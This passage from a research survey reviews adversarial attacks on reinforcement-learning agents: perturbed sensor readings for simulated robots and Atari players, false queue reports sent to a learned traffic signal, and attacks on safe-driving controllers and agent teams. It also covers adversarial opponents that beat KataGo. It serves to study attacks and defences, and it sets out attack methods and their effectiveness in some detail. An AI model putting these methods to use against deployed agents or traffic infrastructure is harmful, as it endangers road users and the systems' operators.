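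The share also depends heavily on the agent. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked a different set of trained robots. Knowing the reward made nearly all the difference for their Walker, since MaxDiff lowered its reward only from 4,620 to 4,469, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 914. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 376 inputs, knowing the reward hardly mattered, as MaxDiff cut the reward from 5,271 to 1,140 and Robust Sarsa cut it to 1,036.

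Stealing the agent's own critic is a poor substitute for seeing the rewards. In the 2021 tests, HalfCheetah scored 5,761 under an attack guided by the critic, more than it scored under random noise. The critic of an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation rates states, not actions. An attacker can use it to find readings that describe a terrible situation, but the robot's response to them may still be good in its actual situation.

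### When reward information didn't help

The ranking is less consistent on Atari games. Sun and colleagues compared Huang's attack, which they call MinBest, with the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which they call MinQ. MinQ tries to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value, so it relies on an estimate of future reward.

With a perturbation limit of only 0.0002 per pixel, MinBest lowered a DQN agent's Pong score from a perfect 21 to −10, while MinQ lowered it to 14. MinBest did more damage in six of the seven games tested with DQN agents, and MinQ did more in Road Runner. One plausible reason is that a trained agent rarely takes the actions it ranks last, so its Q-values for them may be unreliable. It may also take a larger perturbation to make the agent choose one particular bad action than to stop it from choosing the best one.

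SA-RL made almost no progress in any of the Atari games. Under its attack, the Pong agent still scored 20, even though SA-RL had full access to the rewards and as many training steps as PA-AD. In an Atari game, SA-RL has to learn how to alter every pixel of an image, compared with a few dozen numbers for a robot. PA-AD only had to learn which of at most 18 actions to aim for, and it reduced the Pong agent's score to −21, the worst possible.

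So an attacker can know the reward and still be unable to exploit it. PA-AD's advantage over attacks that don't use rewards was also sometimes small. On Seaquest, the DQN agent scored 2,337 points under an improved version of MinBest and 2,304 under PA-AD.

### A visible outcome in place of the reward

SA-RL's attacker reads the reward at every step, which an outsider usually can't do. A robot's training reward may include penalties for motor effort or contact forces, and the attacker would have to know their exact weights. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave their attacker only the visible outcome, success or failure. For the walking robots, success means running far enough.

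The stand-in reward makes learning harder because it gives the attacker so little information. If early attacks never make the robot fail, they all get the same score and the attacker has nothing to learn from. Zheng and colleagues' method, IMAP, adds a bonus for exploration. They tried four kinds of bonus, and the best on average rewards the attacker for driving the robot into states that earlier versions of the attack didn't reach. IMAP measures how new a state is by its distance from similar recorded states. An optional rule reduces the bonus during training whenever it distracts from making the robot fail.

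They also retrained SA-RL with the same visible outcome. This reduced Hopper's score to 80, Walker's to 1,253, HalfCheetah's to 0 and Ant's to 351. The best version of IMAP for each robot reduced the scores to 80, 895, 0 and 188. The budgets and the robots' scores without an attack were the same as those of Sun and colleagues, so these results can be roughly compared with the earlier table. Hopper and Walker did no better against IMAP than against SA-RL with the true reward. HalfCheetah and Ant stopped making progress but did not run backwards, which makes sense because the attacker gains nothing by making a robot do worse once it has failed.

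The comparison is only rough because the two groups trained their attackers separately. A score of exactly 0 with no variation over 300 episodes also suggests they may have scored HalfCheetah differently.

In nine other tasks, the robots had to reach a goal or cross a distant line, and their reward recorded little more than whether they succeeded. Their average score was 0.97 without an attack, 0.40 under SA-RL, and 0.21 under IMAP with the rule for reducing the bonus. In a two-legged walking task, SA-RL lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.85, while IMAP lowered it to −0.04 with a tenth of the allotted training. Both attackers had the same information about the outcome, so the method of exploration mattered more here than any extra knowledge of the reward.

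An IMAP attacker still needs a lot of access. The attacker must observe the robot's true state and alter its sensor readings at every step, for hundreds of thousands or millions of practice steps.

### Attackers with objectives of their own

An attacker may have a goal other than minimising the agent's reward. *RAT* gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attack that minimises its reward keeps it away from the coins, but an attacker who wants to cause damage would rather steer it into a bomb. The lemma still applies if the attacker's own reward replaces −r, and the problem then no longer depends on the agent's reward.

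Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, demonstrated this on eight Pong agents that had learned to win. The attackers wanted the ball to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not this won the point. They placed a second network in front of each agent to perturb the screen image before the agent saw it. They then trained the two networks together as a single new player, with a reward of 1 for each hit in the middle fifth, but updated only the weights of the added network.

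Without an attack, each agent hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames, more or less by accident. Under attack, the agents hit it as often as five agents that Tretschk and colleagues had trained from scratch to do so. The perturbations were barely visible, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.017, and wouldn't have bothered a human player.

They also tried a simpler method, in which an agent trained to hit the middle chose the move and FGSM pushed the victim towards it. On the five agents they had trained themselves, this forced the chosen move 86% to 95% of the time and worked about as well as the added network. On three agents with longer training, it succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time, and the added network was clearly better.

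The attacker needs the victim's weights and a copy of the game to train the added network, but doesn't need the reward for winning. If the developers update the agent, the attacker has to retrain the network.

It is easy to write down a reward for hitting the middle of a line, but harder for a behaviour like "walk as if injured". In *RAT*, people compare pairs of short clips and pick the one closer to what they want. A reward model r̂ learns to predict their choices, with the probability that they prefer clip 1 to clip 2 given by

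P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. If the sums are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. A separate policy learns to behave in the way that scores well under r̂, and the attacker trains perturbations that make the victim's action probabilities match it. In simulated robot tasks, this produced the chosen behaviours more reliably than earlier attacks did. It also worked on Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded data and choose actions much as a language model predicts words.

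### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Attacks that use the reward have become stronger, but so have gradient attacks that don't. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked simulations of two commercial four-legged robots. Their method, STAR, uses the policy's weights to decide whether to raise or lower each of the robot's 34 readings. It uses the negative of the robot's reward to learn which readings to disturb most.

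On the Aliengo robot, with ε = 0.025, STAR cut the reward by 33.9%. The best gradient attack that doesn't use rewards cut it by 28.4%, or 84% as much. This attack is a version of FGSM that takes 20 small steps and randomly transforms the input at each. Plain FGSM cut the reward by 13.0% and random noise by 1.5%. The scores under the two strongest attacks varied between episodes by more than the difference between their averages, so knowing the reward gives a modest advantage here.

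STAR's figures also show that a drop in reward can be a poor measure of visible harm. The robot earns 0.3 for each metre per second of speed, up to a limit, and loses a small amount for the force in its joints. Under STAR its speed fell from 3.78 to 3.27 metres per second, which accounts for roughly half of the lost reward. The rest came from extra force in the joints, which a bystander would hardly notice.

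The attack by He and colleagues (2026) uses a transformer that takes its earlier perturbations into account, so that each one builds on the last. It is trained on records of past attacks, including the agent's rewards, to favour the perturbations that led to the largest losses of reward. In Breakout, a DQN agent scored 356 without an attack, 34 under FGSM and 7 under the new attack. FGSM, which doesn't use the reward, therefore caused 92% as much damage as the new attack. PA-AD was slightly weaker than FGSM, leaving the agent with 46, although it had beaten the basic gradient attack in all of its developers' Atari tests.

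The gap widened when the attackers had to use a surrogate. FGSM left the agent with 118 points, PA-AD with 98 and the new attack with 28, so FGSM did 73% as much damage as the new attack. In this test, the reward helped most when the attacker couldn't read the target's weights. But even the FGSM attacker had used the game's reward to prepare, as in Huang's surrogate tests.

### Training robots to withstand attacks

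Training under attack worked for Kos and Song's Pong player, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that it can also ruin an agent. A Hopper agent attacked on half of its training steps later scored 174 with no attack, compared with 3,168 for one trained normally.

Their alternative, SA-PPO, builds on the theorem about D. During training, the algorithm estimates how far an allowed perturbation could move the robot's action and penalises the policy for it. The penalty makes the robot respond more smoothly to its readings but can also make it less capable. HalfCheetah's normal reward, for example, fell from 7,117 to 3,632.

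The 2021 paper introduced ATLA, which alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the current agent and training the agent against the current attacker. Its strongest version includes the SA-PPO penalty and gives the agent a memory. Memory helps because a robot that can't trust its present readings can check them against earlier ones. On the small grid, a controller with eight internal memory states almost cancelled the attack's effect. But memory alone was not enough for the robots. An ordinary HalfCheetah with a memory still ran backwards under attack.

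Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker in this training with their own and called the result PA-ATLA. They tested the strongest version of ATLA alongside it. In the table, each cell gives the reward without an attack and then the lowest reward under any of the five attacks:

| Training | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
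| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

The PA-ATLA robots kept between 44% and 61% of their normal reward under the worst attack, and PA-ATLA lowered their performance only slightly when there was no attack. Results like these depend on which attacks the researchers try. The ATLA version of Ant earned a reward of 3,765 under SA-RL, the strongest attack known when ATLA's developers tested it, but only 220 under PA-AD.

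Robust training works much better against attackers who don't know the reward. Under MaxDiff, the PA-ATLA robots kept 91% to 97% of their normal reward. MaxDiff did 47% to 69% as much damage as SA-RL on the standard robots, but only 8% to 23% as much on the PA-ATLA robots. Once a robot's actions no longer change sharply in response to small changes in its observations, an attacker has to find the few changes that matter, which requires some measure of harm.

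That measure can still be the visible outcome. Zheng and colleagues attacked published ATLA robots with the same normal scores as those in the table. Using the visible outcome, the best version of IMAP for each robot reduced the scores to 1,536 for Hopper, 2,868 for Walker, 4,202 for HalfCheetah and 2,611 for Ant. SA-RL, using the true reward, had reduced them to 1,772, 3,663, 5,058 and 3,765. SA-RL also did more damage to all four robots when Zheng and colleagues trained it with the visible outcome, so part of the difference may come from how each group trained its attackers. PA-AD, which used both the weights and the reward, did even more damage.

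IMAP also cut the reward of robots trained with WocaR, a more recent defence that estimates an agent's worst-case reward during training and tries to raise it. Reward fell by 55% for Hopper, 34% for Walker and 38% for HalfCheetah. The Walker trained with WocaR had learned to crouch as it walked, which kept it stable, and SA-RL could neither knock it over nor slow it down. IMAP made it lean too far forward and fall.

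## Outsiders attacking a traffic signal, a robot and a team of agents

The strongest attacks on simulated robots used the robot's weights, its rewards, or at least many thousands of practice steps with control over its sensors. An outsider, such as a person with a radio transmitter beside a road, has none of these but can watch part of what an agent does and feed it some false information. Experiments on traffic signals, robots and teams of agents have tested how much an outsider has to observe before the false information does harm.

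### False reports from one road

In Saleh and colleagues' attack on a traffic signal, the attacker is a single compromised vehicle or roadside transmitter on the northern road into the junction. The attacker sees only the four of the controller's sixteen inputs that describe this road's two lanes, and the combination of lights that the controller shows. It cannot see the controller's weights or rewards, or the traffic on the other three roads.

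The attacker can change only the two queue lengths, and can only raise them. The controller's software divides each queue by 40, so a lane with 4 waiting vehicles appears as 0.10. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can raise that to 0.35, which represents 14 vehicles. This adds ten false vehicles to each lane, or twenty in total.

To prepare, the attacker logs two runs of ordinary traffic and trains a surrogate policy π̂ to predict the lights from the four visible numbers. The surrogate is right only 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on all sixteen numbers. During the attack, the attacker's software computes which lights the surrogate predicts, then searches for the false queue lengths that make the surrogate least likely to predict them. The search takes ten gradient steps of 0.15ε each and, like the surrogate's training, uses no reward.

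Saleh and colleagues ran each attack on eight simulations with different random traffic. They also tried two rules that need no surrogate. One always adds the maximum number of false vehicles, and the other adds a random number. The table shows the average wait in seconds for all vehicles in the simulation:

| Attack | What the attacker observes | 10 false vehicles per lane | 20 false vehicles per lane |
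|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate, own road | four numbers and the lights | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate, all roads | sixteen numbers and the lights | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Maximum inflation | nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The surrogate that observed one road did about as much damage as the one that observed the whole junction. Even an attacker who observed nothing, trained no model and always reported the longest possible queue did at least as much damage as either surrogate.

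### Why knowing the controller bought so little

An attacker who alters an Atari player's input has to choose a direction for each of 28,224 numbers, and the gradient supplies them all. At the junction, the attacker can alter only two numbers, the reported queues, and can only raise them. The attacker would have guessed to do that without the surrogate's gradient. The calculated attack takes ten search steps, and seven in the same direction are enough to reach the limit, so it usually produces the same report as the simple rule.

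Even knowing the controller's weights hardly helped the attacker. In a separate comparison with ten false vehicles per lane, the surrogate attack raised the average wait to 16.4 seconds, and an attacker with the real weights, under the same restrictions, raised it to 17.0. When Saleh and colleagues removed the restrictions, so that the attacker could raise or lower all sixteen numbers, the wait reached 56.4 seconds. No roadside transmitter could do this, because it would have to erase real queues on other roads. The extra 39 seconds came from being able to change more of the input, but it is unclear how much also depended on knowing the weights, because nobody tried the wider changes without them.

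Random inflation was weaker, probably because it added fewer vehicles on average. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the limit, inflation of up to 20 vehicles added an average of 10. Its result of 16.2 seconds is close to the 17.5 seconds for a steady 10, so the average amount added seems to matter more than the pattern.

The least effective attack used a rule that Saleh and colleagues adapted from earlier work, sending false reports only when the surrogate rated a decision as critical. It acted at about 4% of decisions and left the average wait at 5.2 seconds. They note that the rule would need retuning for this controller, which rarely came close to the rule's threshold.

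The surrogate still has some uses. With it, the attacker sends false reports at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and can choose between disrupting traffic and winning green lights. But Saleh and colleagues don't report separate waiting times for the two objectives, so the value of the choice is hard to judge.

### Who waited longer

With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The controller gave the attacker's road a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%. It also changed the lights less often, so extra yellow phases didn't cause the delay.

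Half a second is a small gain for a driver who wants to get home sooner. Maximum inflation was worse for this purpose, leaving a wait of 2.1 seconds on the attacker's road, while random inflation reduced it to 1.1 seconds. The rule that did the most harm to others therefore did almost nothing for the attacker, whose road had little waiting to begin with.

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) studied a group of cooperating cars crossing a network of learned traffic signals. Each car decides how many vehicles to pretend to be. The cars learn this by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the negative of the group's average waiting time since the last decision. They compute this reward from their own waiting times, so they don't need access to the signals' reward function. The attack substantially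 reduced the group's total travel time, although the benefit shrank as more cars joined, since they sometimes need green lights in different directions.

Some signal systems that do not use reinforcement learning also rely on such reports. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, had already used a surrogate to plan false reports against one of them, an existing system called I-SIG.

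The junction result comes from a simulation of one intersection with one attacked road, but it is fairly stable within that simulation. When Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers, ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the controller in the table was more vulnerable than most. The attack also worked with 20% more or less traffic. But the researchers assumed that whoever counts the vehicles will accept ten invented ones per lane, and they didn't test simple defences such as rejecting a queue that grows faster than vehicles can arrive.

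With fixed timings, the average wait at the same junction was 38.9 seconds. The learned controller kept the wait shorter than that even with twenty false vehicles per lane, and only the unrealizable attack made it longer than with fixed timings.

### Learning by eavesdropping

The attacker at the junction barely needed to observe anything, because it was obvious how to change the signal's input to cause harm. Few agents have an input like that. An outsider attacking a robot or an agent that plays a video game usually has to learn something from watching.

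Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared what different observations are worth. Their attacker can alter the frames that an Atari player receives but can't use the game to train a surrogate agent. What the attacker can overhear varies, and so does the network the attacker trains:

- With the frames alone, the network predicts the next frame. Since the agent's moves change the picture, the network indirectly learns something about the agent's behaviour.
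- With frames and rewards, it predicts the total future reward from each frame, much like a critic.
- With frames and actions, it imitates the agent.

In each case the attacker computes a perturbation that disturbs the network's own prediction, then adds it to the real agent's input. The attack depends on the perturbation transferring between networks that do quite different jobs. Inkawhich and colleagues expected it to transfer because networks trained on related tasks respond to similar parts of the picture.

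They tested agents trained with DQN and proximal policy optimisation on four games. The imitators worked best, about as well as a surrogate trained in the game itself. The networks trained on rewards generally needed larger perturbations to do the same damage. Frame prediction was usually weakest, but on Breakout it roughly matched the imitator, probably because each Breakout frame almost determines the next.

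Seeing the agent's actions was more useful to an eavesdropper than seeing its rewards, though rewards did help with timing. An attacker who overheard everything could predict the frame that would follow each possible action, estimate each frame's value, and attack only when those values differed widely. This worked better than attacking at random moments but less well than timing the attack with a surrogate trained in the game.

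Attacks can work much better when the attacker records more of the agent's behaviour. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. Perturbations computed on the copy changed a DQN agent's action about 3 times in a 500-step episode after 1,000 recorded steps, and 175 times after 5,000. For an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation, the figures were 75 and 174. The attacker also read the agent's rewards and had a replica of its environment, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would have worked from recorded actions alone.

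### Could random noise do the same?

A crafted perturbation is only useful to an attacker if it does more harm than random noise of the same size. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that earlier research had neglected this comparison, and that their own attacks did no more harm than such noise.

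Their attacker watches 500 episodes and trains a network to predict the agent's actions from its recent observations and moves, with no access to rewards, weights or the training environment. For DQN agents, the network predicted the correct next action 93% of the time on the pole-balancing task, 86% on Space Invaders and 97% on Pong. On the pole-balancing task, perturbations computed with this network changed the agent's action more often than random noise did. However, on all three tasks they lowered the agent's score by about as much as random noise did.

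One reason, as with the simulated robots, is that changing an action doesn't necessarily make the result worse. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the imitator was trained only on the agent playing well, so it hasn't learned how the agent behaves in trouble. A successful attack puts the agent in those situations, and the perturbations become less effective as the game goes on.

Kos and Song had found a huge difference between crafted and random perturbations on Pong, but their attacker had access to the agent's weights. Their agent was also more robust, coping with random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel and failing badly only from 0.05. Zhao's Pong agent failed under perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.8, which is about 0.01 per pixel (0.8/84) when spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame. If noise that small is enough to ruin an agent, a crafted perturbation can do little more damage.

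Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small random noise badly hurt ordinary Atari agents. They attributed this to the games' clean, unvarying pictures, which don't expose agents to noise during training. They therefore tested their attacks on agents trained with noise, which tolerated it much better. The imitators' perturbations still cut these agents' scores sharply. So random noise can explain some successful attacks on fragile agents, but not all attacks by outsiders.

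Zhao and colleagues also crafted changes for a purpose unrelated to the score. By changing a single frame, they could alter the action that the agent took several steps later. They imagine an attacker who wants a truck to crash in five seconds, which leaves the attacker time to get out of the way. The success rate varied with the game and the training algorithm, and it was consistently above 70% only when ε exceeded 0.7, a far larger change than the 0.01 that defeats many Atari-playing agents.

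The traffic signal experiment suggests that noise isn't always a strong enough baseline either. Only the comparison with maximum inflation showed that the surrogate didn't matter. The surrogate attack clearly beat random inflation, 15.4 seconds to 9.8, which could have been mistaken for proof that the surrogate helped.

### Twenty recordings of a robot

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a controller's safety rather than its reward. Developers train these controllers to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of steps spent speeding or outside a boundary, below a limit. The attacker tries to raise that cost without being told what counts as unsafe.

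All that the attacker has from the controller is 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, with the observations and actions at each step. The attacker never feeds the controller test inputs to see how it responds. The method has four parts:

1. The attacker trains a new agent in an environment that matches the controller's task, using the task's reward.
2. A network ĉ learns to tell the two apart, giving −1 to situations from the recordings and +1 to situations that the new agent gets into. A high score means that a careful controller would probably not be there. The new agent then trains further with a penalty for high scores, and the two steps repeat once.
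3. Another network, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the present one and the action.
4. The finished agent serves as the surrogate π̂. At each step, the attacker searches for the change δ that leads to the worst predicted situation:

maximise ĉ( f(o, π̂(o + δ)) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size

The true observation o appears inside f because the false reading changes only the robot's choice of action, not its position.

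Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated driving and flying tasks, with three budgets for each. In 12 of the 15 cases it raised the safety cost more than random noise did. In 7 of those it also beat two attacks that used the controller's own critics. At the largest budget on CarRun, where a car has to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, the cost rose from 0.1 to 257 in episodes of at most 300 steps.

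In the other three cases, random noise raised the cost more than the attack did. With ε = 0.10 on DroneRun, a similar task for a drone, the attack raised the cost to about 66 and random noise to about 129. Another test showed how much the attack's goal matters. Fan and colleagues gave the attacker the controller's weights and compared the properly trained network ĉ with versions trained on shuffled labels, which made the attack's goal meaningless. On DroneRun, the proper version raised the cost to 267, but the shuffled versions raised it to only 84, less than random noise did.

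A test on a real robot gives the clearest evidence against the noise objection. The small wheeled robot drove around an indoor track using a camera and measurements of its speed and turning rate. Under the attack, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the planned 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise of the same size and in all 20 runs without an attack. Two simpler attacks, which used the same surrogate but only tried to disrupt the robot's actions, drove it off the track in 10 of 25 runs. When the full attack used the controller's real weights, it succeeded in all 5 runs, so the weights helped somewhat but weren't necessary.

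This attacker was an outsider to the policy but needed access to the robot's software, because the attack changed the numbers that the software had extracted from the camera image. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera itself.

### A reward by another route

Fan and colleagues train the surrogate on the task's reward in an environment that matches the controller's, and have not yet tested one that differs. The attacker doesn't need to intercept any reward from the deployed robot, but does need to know what the robot's task rewards. Training the surrogate to imitate the 20 recordings might remove the need to know this, though that would have to be tested.

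The attack worked about as well when Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different controller for the same task. Across 33 combinations of controllers and budgets, it caused a median of 1.03 times the safety cost of an attack based on the target's own recordings. An attacker may therefore not need to observe the target at all if someone has published data from a similar controller.

The reward was also a poor measure of the harm. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the car's total reward stayed between 247 and 256 under attack, compared with 257 normally, while its speeding violations rose from almost none to about 12 per episode. On DroneRun, larger budgets led to a higher reward and more violations. An attacker who tried only to lower the reward could have missed these failures, and so could a developer who monitored only the reward.

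Adversarial training helped the simulated walkers but gave inconsistent protection here. On CarCircle, where a car must stay between two boundaries, it greatly reduced the damage from random noise, but the crafted attack still raised the cost to between 65 and 72, compared with 97 for an ordinary controller. The best version of a penalty like the one in SA-PPO cut the cost to 0.8. However, such penalties can make the controller worse at its job, and one roughly halved its normal reward on DroneRun. Adding noise to the recordings before releasing them sometimes made the attack stronger.

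Other recent attacks labelled "black-box" also depend on rewards. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that see images, and trains a network to estimate the agent's total reward under attack. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks teams of agents. The attacker imitates the team from its observations and actions, which needs no reward, but a second network decides which agent to mislead and towards which action. That network learns from the negative of the team's reward, and the attacker controls the environment during its training.

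### Breaking up a team

Andam and colleagues also denied the attacker access to the rewards and the actions. Their targets are agents that have to cooperate, so the attacker can try to disrupt that cooperation without knowing anything about the policy. If two robots must catch the same moving object, making each of them see it in a different place may be enough.

Their first attack, Misalign, reads the agents' observations and nothing else. Members of a team usually see related things, so a network f can learn to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of its teammates, o₋ᵢ. Its average error over n agents is

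L(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

A low error means that the agents' observations agree. During the attack, the software searches for small changes that make the error as large as possible, so that the observations conflict. Most tests trained the network on observations from 5,000 steps, but 1,000 could be enough, and more data didn't consistently help.

The second attack, Hadamard, doesn't read anything. It pushes the agents' observations in directions at right angles to one another, using a grid of plus and minus signs called a Hadamard matrix. For four agents with four readings each, the changes would be:

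| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| Agent 2 | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε |
| Agent 3 | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |
| Agent 4 | +ε | −ε | −ε | +ε |

Any two agents receive the same change in two readings and opposite changes in the other two. Every change uses the full budget. The attacker needs to know only the number of agents, the number of readings each one has and the range of values those readings can take.

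Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks in which agents collected food on a grid, fetched shelves in a warehouse or fought battles in StarCraft. They compared the attacks with a white-box attack and with an imitator trained on observations and actions. They also met Zhao's demand for a proper noise baseline by trying several kinds of random noise at each budget and keeping whichever did the most damage.

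In 6 of the 10 food-collecting tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitator. In the warehouse, the new attacks usually came close to it. In five of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign beat the imitator at many budgets, and in two of them it came very close to the white-box attack. Attackers therefore often did not need to know the agents' actions, although that knowledge had made the imitator the best of the snooping attacks on single Atari players. The imitator had only 5,000 steps to learn from in these tests, which may have weakened it.

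Hadamard consistently beat the best random noise when the agents were collecting food or working in the warehouse, but it was hardly better than noise in three of the StarCraft battles. Part of the reason may be that long random patterns of plus and minus signs are already nearly at right angles to each other, so a Hadamard matrix adds little. The typical overlap between two random patterns is about 1/√d for d readings, which is 0.26 for the 15 readings of some food collectors but only 0.06 for the 285 readings in the largest battle. Pattern length can't fully explain the difference, because some of the warehouse robots have 351 readings and Hadamard still beat noise there.

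Sometimes the attacks only slowed a team down rather than stopping it from finishing its task. In the worst case, collecting the food took almost four times as long. Andam and colleagues argue that researchers should measure such delays more often, because a delay may be the most harm a constrained attacker can do, and it wastes energy and money.

Both attacks assume that the attacker can alter several agents' inputs at once. When the attacker reached only half of the team, Misalign stayed effective, while Hadamard lost more of its strength. Reading the observations also helped the attacker choose targets. Andam and colleagues used Misalign's network to pick the agents whose observations agreed most with the others', then applied Hadamard's changes to those agents. Returns fell by a further 6 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the set of tasks.

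## Go programs beaten by a trained opponent

The attackers described so far alter the agent's inputs directly, such as pixels, sensor readings or traffic reports. Most people who encounter a deployed agent can't do that. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by physically doing something in front of it. A trader can send orders to an exchange but can't change anyone else's. The paper studies an attacker with only this kind of influence, who controls another player in the agent's world, obeys the rules, and tries to create situations the agent handles badly.

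### Why a frozen agent is easier to beat

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that play two-player games in MuJoCo. In one game, a two-legged runner has to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The other games are a football penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. Other researchers had trained the robots against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps.

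Learning to beat an opponent that is also learning is difficult, because a strategy that works now may stop working as the opponent adapts. But a frozen policy always responds to a given state with the same probabilities, so only the attacker's moves are left to choose, and the two-player game becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. The lemma about the worst attack on a robot's sensors uses the same reduction, except that the attacker chooses false observations instead of moves.

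Suppose a frozen rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round against it, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.25. An attacker who only counts wins and losses will settle on paper without learning the program's probabilities. If the program were still learning, it would start to play more scissors.

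Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers in the same way, with a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. The attackers could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

### Winning by lying down

The trained blocker collapses into a contorted heap and never stands up. The runner fails to get past it in 86% of games, compared with 47% against a normal blocker.

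To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. This runner won 99% of its games against the collapsed blocker but lost 78% against a normal one, which was worse than before. The collapsed blocker had therefore been winning because the sight of its posture made the runner's policy produce bad actions, not because it was physically in the way. Altered pixels in an Atari frame have a similar effect, but here the attacker changed the input by moving a body.

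Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough. Opponents that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the running and sumo games, although they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs. The attack also worked less well in sumo, where the rules restricted it. A wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of theirs, less often than against normal opponents.

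Later attackers won in other ways without using more information. Zheng and colleagues used IMAP to train a blocker using only the visible result. It learned to intercept the runner and stopped it in 84% of games.

### A program far stronger than any human

These robots played worse than people would, so poor training might have caused their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A group of stones with no empty point next to it is captured, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

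KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs candidate moves and an estimated chance of winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. KataGo is therefore one of the deployed agents that still use a value estimate, though it receives no reward during a match. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access to it. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass.

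The attacker's network started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. An untrained network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore began with early, weaker versions of KataGo, moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough, and later increased KataGo's search. They also trained the network on side tasks, such as predicting which player would own each point on the board, so that it could learn even from lost games. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

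The first attack exploited the scoring rules used to train KataGo, which give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left stones scattered through KataGo's territory and kept a small corner free of KataGo's stones. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

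### The ring of stones

Repeating the training against the patched program revealed a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Human players easily avoid this mistake.

The attack also worked on KataGo without the patch, even when it searched far more than it needs to beat the best humans:

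| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps against the attack but is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, which suggests that its strategy doesn't depend on looking far ahead.

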